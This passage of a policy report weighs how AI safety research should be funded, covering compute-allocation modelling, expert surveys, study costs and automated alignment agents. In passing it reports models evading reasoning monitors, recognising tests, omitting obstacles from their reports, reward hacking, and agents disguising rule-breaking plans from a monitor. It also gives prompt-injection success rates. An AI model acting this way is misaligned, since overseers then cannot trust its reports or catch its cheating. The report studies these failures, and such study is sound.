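Customers are therefore the better source of compute if they can use all the freed chips, and capability research is better if they can use none. Capability research is the better source as long as reaching the end of the takeoff period would raise the value of the service by less than about 34%. Since that value grows with the square root of compute, the funding threshold is a customer share of 0.352 × 1.343², or about 63.5%, up from 35.2%. If customers could use more than that share of all compute after the takeoff period, the compute for extra safety research should come from them. If they could use less, capability research should contribute as well.

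The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If capability research starts with 65% of the compute instead of 50%, losing one percentage point delays it less, and the threshold rises to 97%. Research then becomes the cheaper source of compute even if customers can use every freed chip. Gan thinks this may describe Anthropic, since at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But that figure includes free users and internal use of its models, so the share for research could be well below the level at which it becomes the cheaper source.

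The answer also depends on how much customers value additional compute. If its value diminishes faster than the square root implies, the loss from taking more of it from them soon becomes large. A regulator willing to impose larger losses on customers faces the same problem. Once the permitted loss exceeds about 30%, the next unit of compute in the model comes from capability research, regardless of what happens to the chips afterwards.

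### From 75% to 51%

In the model, it is also better to do safety research early, because early knowledge protects against nearly all the danger still to come, and customers lose less when the company has fewer chips and weaker models. All the allocations below keep capability research at 50%, and customers lose the same 11.5% in all but the first.

| Allocation | Share of compute for safety | Probability of catastrophe |
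|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75.0% |
| Constant increase | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | more than a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

About 17 points of the 24-point fall in risk come from the additional safety compute, and almost seven from using it early. When Gan let the regulator take compute from capability research as well, the risk fell by less than another point.

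Gan's result that a better allocation of compute would cut the danger from AI to 51% depends on an assumed starting probability of 75%, so it should not be read as a forecast. The 75% comes from AI Futures Project, which had said it was highly uncertain and gave the number "for the sake of example". When Gan started from 25% instead, the same kind of allocation reduced the probability to 14%. In both cases the cumulative hazard fell by about half, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second.

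The halving also follows from assumptions. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the beginning would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. The 40% is also an example figure, and treating it as the effect of a pause was his own decision. If safety research is less productive than this, the same compute will reduce the risk by less. The model can't be used as evidence that safety research works, because Gan built in the assumption that it does.

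The main case also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. In a variant where it continues, one fixed allocation with the same 11.5% loss to customers left a 99% chance of catastrophe. The model includes only one company and represents its rivals as a deadline. It defines "safety research" as anything that makes losing control of AI less likely, so the results don't apply to a classifier that stops people from getting help with weapons.

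The model is useful for identifying which facts would settle the argument over who should pay. A company could measure how its research slows when it loses compute, and how many more chips its customers could use. A regulator could then use those measurements to calculate a threshold for that company without deciding whether the risk is 75% or 25%.

### Comparing 6% with one-third

Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, while the one-third target is a share of a research budget, which also includes salaries, so Anthropic would not necessarily have to multiply its safety effort by five or six to meet the target. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on research compute and $2 billion on research staff. If 6% of the compute spending and 20% of the staff costs go to safety, it spends $600 million plus $400 million, or about 8% of the whole budget. To reach one-third, or $4 billion, it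 would need to spend four times as much.

The compute proposals are also percentages of different totals, because some include the chips that serve customers and others don't. The table converts them all to shares of a company's total compute. Where a source gives only a share of research compute, the conversion assumes that research of all kinds uses 55% of the company's compute, the starting value in Gan's model.

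| | Safety as a share of all compute | Safety as a share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | about 3% | 6% |
| Start of the model | 5% | 9% |
| Constant increase in the model | 15% | 23% |
| One-third target, applied to compute | 18% | 33% |
| Proposed minimum of 25% | 25% | at least 83% |

The last proposal would require much more than the one-third target, although 25% looks smaller. It would also take the compute from capability research instead of customers. In the model's main case, customers give up a fifth of their compute and capability research gives up none. Under the proposed minimums, customers' share would rise from 45% to at least 70%, and capability research would lose at least nine-tenths of its share.

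The definitions of safety also differ. Anthropic's share would probably be higher than 6% under the broader definition that Bengio and colleagues use, but the company hasn't published the figures needed to calculate the difference.

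## Would larger budgets solve these problems?

People who want much larger budgets for safety research, such as the one-third share that Bengio and colleagues propose, usually rely on five claims:

1. The problems won't go away by themselves as models improve.
2. Companies spend too little on them because much of the benefit goes to other people.
3. The research is expensive, since it needs leading models, computing power and expert testers.
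4. More money would produce progress.
5. The harm avoided would be worth more than the research costs.

The argument needs all five. If only three people could do the work, for example, another billion dollars would mostly raise their pay.

### Better models still fail

Newer models behave better in some respects. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model handles ambiguous instructions better than earlier models, filling in routine gaps itself but waiting for the user's input on consequential decisions. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises prompt injection results that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. Attackers with up to 15 attempts hijacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Capability alone probably doesn't explain that gap, since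 AISI found that it accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness to attack.

Other failures persist or get worse. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It also left known obstacles out of its reports more often. OpenAI changed what the model refuses after finding that its resistance to jailbreaks had declined. Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that even an unchanged score on most alignment tests means OpenAI is falling behind, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. Nobody has measured how much more misleading the tests have become, but the increased signs that the model recognises them support his concern.

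Even the best rates leave many failures. Gray Swan wants the rate of reward hacking to be very close to zero because, as Cawley reports, agents get many chances to cheat in an ordinary day's work. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8%, a million such chances would produce 8,000 shortcuts. Models have improved most where developers worked on a particular failure, which supports the claim that these problems need research of their own.

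### Who pays and who benefits

Suppose a safeguard costs a company $50 million to develop and prevents $200 million of expected harm, only $20 million of which would have fallen on the company. The company loses $30 million by developing it, but society as a whole gains $150 million. Economists expect companies to underinvest in such cases.

*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that companies already have good reason to fix failures that drive away customers, such as a chatbot that gives bad service. It argues that they are likely to neglect fundamental research on how abilities emerge in models, protection against government hackers, and failures that arise when agents from many companies interact, where it may be unclear who is liable.

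If a jailbreak helped someone build a bioweapon, most of the harm would fall on people outside the AI company. But a jailbreak also cost Anthropic weeks of sales when the US government restricted access to Fable 5, so the company has a strong reason to pay for better classifiers itself. A government grant for the same work might just replace money that Anthropic would have spent.

Research grants also can't help where companies neglect methods that already exist, and FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that some do. Bengio and colleagues recommend making developers legally liable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, which would give them a reason to adopt existing safeguards.

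### What a serious study costs

A thorough test of a guardrail needs expert attackers, a realistic test environment, suitable data and computing power. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour in their study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The table uses that rate for people and assumes $3 an hour for a specialised chip.

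| What the study needs | Example | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert attackers | 1,736 hours against Anthropic's newest classifiers | $260,000 |
| Specialised data | Biology questions and documents for *Deep Ignorance* | more than $200,000 |
| A realistic new test | Five months to build AISI's hardest hacking test | $120,000 per full-time person |
| A small model trained from the beginning | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | $50,000 |
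| Runs of a finished test | 12 attempts at AISI's hacking test | $2,000 |
| Short fine-tuning experiments | 150 methods, half an hour each on one chip | $225 |

These figures are illustrations, except for the data cost, which is a sum someone paid. The cost of training the small model is based on the standard estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token and assumes a chip that does 400 trillion operations a second.

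A study that needed everything in the table would cost about $630,000, most of it for experts and data. Computing becomes the main expense only when researchers have to train large models from scratch. A model with 100 times as many parameters and 20 times as much data would need 2,000 times as much computing, which would cost about $100 million per attempt. An ordinary research grant could therefore cover testing a new classifier, but not testing a new way to filter a leading model's training data.

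Good tests also become obsolete. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its new hacking test, a simulated company network. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. AISI was measuring what the model could do without its public safeguards. The same can happen to a test of safeguards, and then the experts have to build another.

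Some of the data researchers need is not for sale. They need samples of real traffic to measure false refusals properly, and they need the model's activations to test a new probe. AI companies own both, so even a well-funded outside team needs their permission.

### What experts thought $10 million could do

The best evidence on whether extra money would help comes from *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025). *Expert Survey* listed 105 areas of technical research and asked experts to rate the ones they knew from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Importance was whether solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability was whether an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. Each area's score, out of 25, was its average importance rating multiplied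 by its average tractability rating.

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
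| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales. Optimism was broad, but small changes in the ratings could reorder the areas. If one of the three people who rated the importance of emergence had given it a 3 instead of a 5, its score would have dropped to about 18.4, the lowest in the table. Agent monitoring, the area closest to guardrails, has the best-supported score because nine people rated it.

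O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 people, mainly authors of important papers in each area, so the respondents may also have been too hopeful about their own subjects. The survey closed in March 2025, before most of the attacks and safeguards in use today appeared. Six of the ten highest-ranked areas were about better tests of dangerous abilities. Funding these areas would help developers learn more about what a model could do, but it wouldn't stop the model from doing it.

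The experts rated eight areas as very important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. Some were large engineering projects, such as controlling access to model weights, securing supply chains and building hardware that protects data while processing it. Others, including some interpretability research, required a deeper understanding of how models work. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues think these areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years.

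Spending $10 million on each of the 105 areas would cost $1.05 billion, less than the main charitable funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026 alone. But the experts rated each area separately and didn't say what would happen if all 105 programmes were hiring at once.

### Too few researchers

Organisations that specialise in technical AI safety had roughly 600 full-time staff in 2025, about twice as many as in 2022. This figure excludes many academics and some Chinese groups who work on the same problems. Staff numbers have grown by about a fifth a year since 2010, but charitable funding may more than triple in one year. If money grows that much faster than the number of people who can use it, funders will pay more for the same work or support weaker projects.

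Training more people is an obvious use for the money. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a US fellowship for doctoral students and young researchers that would cost about $40 million a year, including small grants. It could begin as a pilot costing $5–10 million. Because the field is so young, new researchers may become useful fairly quickly. The 28 people Chen and colleagues hired as experienced researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of only two and a half years, though each had written a paper on a relevant problem. People who can lead a research programme, or judge which programmes to fund, probably take longer to train.

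### AI agents as safety researchers

If AI systems could do the research, funders could buy more of it without waiting for people to train. Chen and colleagues tested this at Anthropic on ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong), jailbreaks and prompt injection. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix each failure in a small open model:

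1. Four agents surveyed the research literature.
2. Five others each chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent's program trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result.
5. The agents shared their findings and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

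On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 60% to 80% would have achieved half of the possible improvement. The researchers combined the improvements on three to five benchmarks by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

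The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark that the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Human experts also contributed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best idea every time, after 6.4 hours on average.

That comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. For three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's abilities scored above zero, so the human scores were easy to beat. Even so, running five agents for 48 hours at $4 an hour cost $960, plus the cost of chips, while eight hours of one expert's time cost $1,200. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

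In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 that had already received some alignment training. It raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the ten failures, so a similar score doesn't mean the two versions were equally safe overall.

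Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents had cheated on 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Usually an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but some agents disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the 39 became a reported method. Agents that tried seriously to avoid detection would be a harder test of the monitoring.

This approach needs a benchmark to optimise, and nobody has one for a failure that hasn't appeared yet. It also depends on fast experiments. If a failure emerged only after an agent had worked for three days, 150 attempts by five agents would take 90 days instead of two. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

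### Whether AI can judge research

Somebody also has to decide which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make this judgment, using 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The models then had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time.

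Even the 60% is weak evidence of good judgement. Random guessing on the 92 pairs would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and if ten models all guessed independently, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one of them did. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. However, the benchmark measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which project will succeed.

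Models do much better when an experiment can settle the matter, as with the agents that Chen and colleagues tested. Open-ended proposals are harder for them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with work that scientists later published. The models chose similar topics but rarely the same concrete approaches. In blind reviews, experts rated the AI proposals furthest behind the human papers on expected success.

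Results on longer projects are similar. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers clearly rejected papers that leading AI agents had produced in open-ended research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six models were given real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

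Better judgement on benchmarks might not be enough for safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment of a new model even if none of them meant to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so ten studies that agree may be little better than one, just as extra guardrail layers may add little protection if they all miss the same attacks.

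Most sciences eventually correct such mistakes because later experiments fail, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that a developer who trusts a wrong assessment may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Their argument applies less strongly to the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied, because benchmarks check those results. AI can therefore relieve the shortage of people who run experiments sooner than the shortage of people who decide what to measure and whether the evidence is good enough. Funders who expect this could spend more on computing and new benchmarks and reserve expert time for checking.

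### Safety budgets that pay for something else

Some safety research also makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trained models to refuse harmful requests and also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Better scalable oversight would let companies train models on harder tasks. Critics worry that a larger safety budget could speed up AI development. Avoiding all such research would rule out much of the most useful work, but a funder can favour projects that add little capability, such as monitors, tests of classifiers and better estimates of rare failures.

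A company can also label work it would have done anyway as "safety". Filtering spam and reducing annoying refusals both improve a product, and both could appear in a safety budget. If a government gives a company $100 million for safety research, and the company would have spent $80 million of its own money on the same projects, the grant buys only $20 million of extra research. Funders can reduce this problem by paying independent groups, or by funding research on questions that no single company has much reason to answer.

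### Grants, prizes, purchases and shared computing

How a funder pays affects what it gets.

| Method | When the funder pays | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Before the work | Open questions, such as how to read a model's internals | The funder pays even if the project fails |
| Prize | After someone reaches a goal | Goals that a judge can test | Entrants need money of their own |
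| Advance market commitment | When someone delivers a product | Well-defined products, such as a secure computing cluster | Someone must specify the product first |
| Shared computing and model access | During the work | Researchers outside the big companies | Companies may limit what outsiders can study |

Prizes work better for attacks than for defences. A judge can confirm a universal jailbreak in an afternoon, but a guardrail that has survived a month of attacks may fail the month after. A prize for defences could hold back most of the award until the winning design had survived a year of paid attacks, though small teams might not be able to wait that long for the money.

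The Federation of American Scientists wants the US government to choose how it funds research according to how mature the technology is. For fundamental research, it recommends quick, small grants, and notes that more than 10% of projects in an earlier programme of this kind led to transformative results. For work with clear milestones, it suggests advance market commitments and focused research organisations, independent teams set up to solve one engineering problem. It also proposes a consortium in which the government pays for staff, universities supply researchers, and AI companies provide models and computing credits in return for early access to the results. This would address the problem of access better than cash would, provided that the companies let researchers test their strongest models and publish unwelcome findings.

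Agencies could start by moving 5–10% of their existing AI research funds to security and reliability. The Institute for Progress (IFP) also wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. A testing body can find out whether companies use the safeguards they have, but it can't replace research on new ones. IFP proposes charity-funded prizes for technology that can verify what AI developers are doing.

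### Is the avoided harm worth the price?

The definitions in the expert survey allow a rough calculation. A $10 million programme pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in 1,000:

$10 million / $10 billion = 0.001

For a $1 trillion disaster, reducing the probability by one in 100,000 would be enough. These thresholds are low, which is a good reason to try many research directions. But nobody has measured how much any of the 105 programmes would reduce the chance of a disaster, so the calculation doesn't show whether any of them would meet its threshold.

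The benefit can also be temporary. Suppose a better classifier on a closed model would prevent $1 billion of expected harm a year, but an open model with the same dangerous ability appears six months later. The classifier then prevents at most about $500 million, and less if attackers already have other ways of getting help. Research that protects people whichever model an attacker uses doesn't lose value this way.

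### Slowing down or preparing for failure

Larger budgets may also fail to produce solutions in time. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some of the problems may require major advances, and that they don't know whether technical work can solve them in time. If a solution takes five year-long experiments, each depending on the one before, doubling the budget won't halve the five years. People who want to slow AI development argue that the safest course is to give the research more time.

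IFP warns that slowing down could delay new medicines and economic growth, which is one reason it prefers a conditional rule. Extra time also helps only if somebody uses it. Bengio and colleagues want both more research and rules that tighten automatically when models gain dangerous abilities. They say that if safety remains too difficult, governments will need extreme measures to stop companies from cutting corners.

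Kapoor and colleagues object to using a slowdown of AI as the main defence. They accept that slowing AI can gain valuable time, but they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want several defences, including alignment, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks, the most neglected. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to resemble earlier technologies.

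Resilience has an important advantage over guardrails because it helps whichever model an attacker uses. A hospital that has repaired its software is safer from attackers using any model, while a classifier on Claude does nothing about an attacker who uses a different one. For hacking and fraud, this is a strong reason to put some of any new money into defences outside the model. It is a weaker reason where recovery is very hard, as after an engineered pandemic. Bengio and colleagues also expect AI systems to eventually get around defences that people build. Stronger defences would then have to use AI, which defenders would first need to know how to make safe.

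Resilience research can also go unused. After GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hacking test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that AI could compromise some British companies' networks. It advised organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Peter Haigh, a senior technology official at the centre, said that none of the advice was new but that it had become more urgent.
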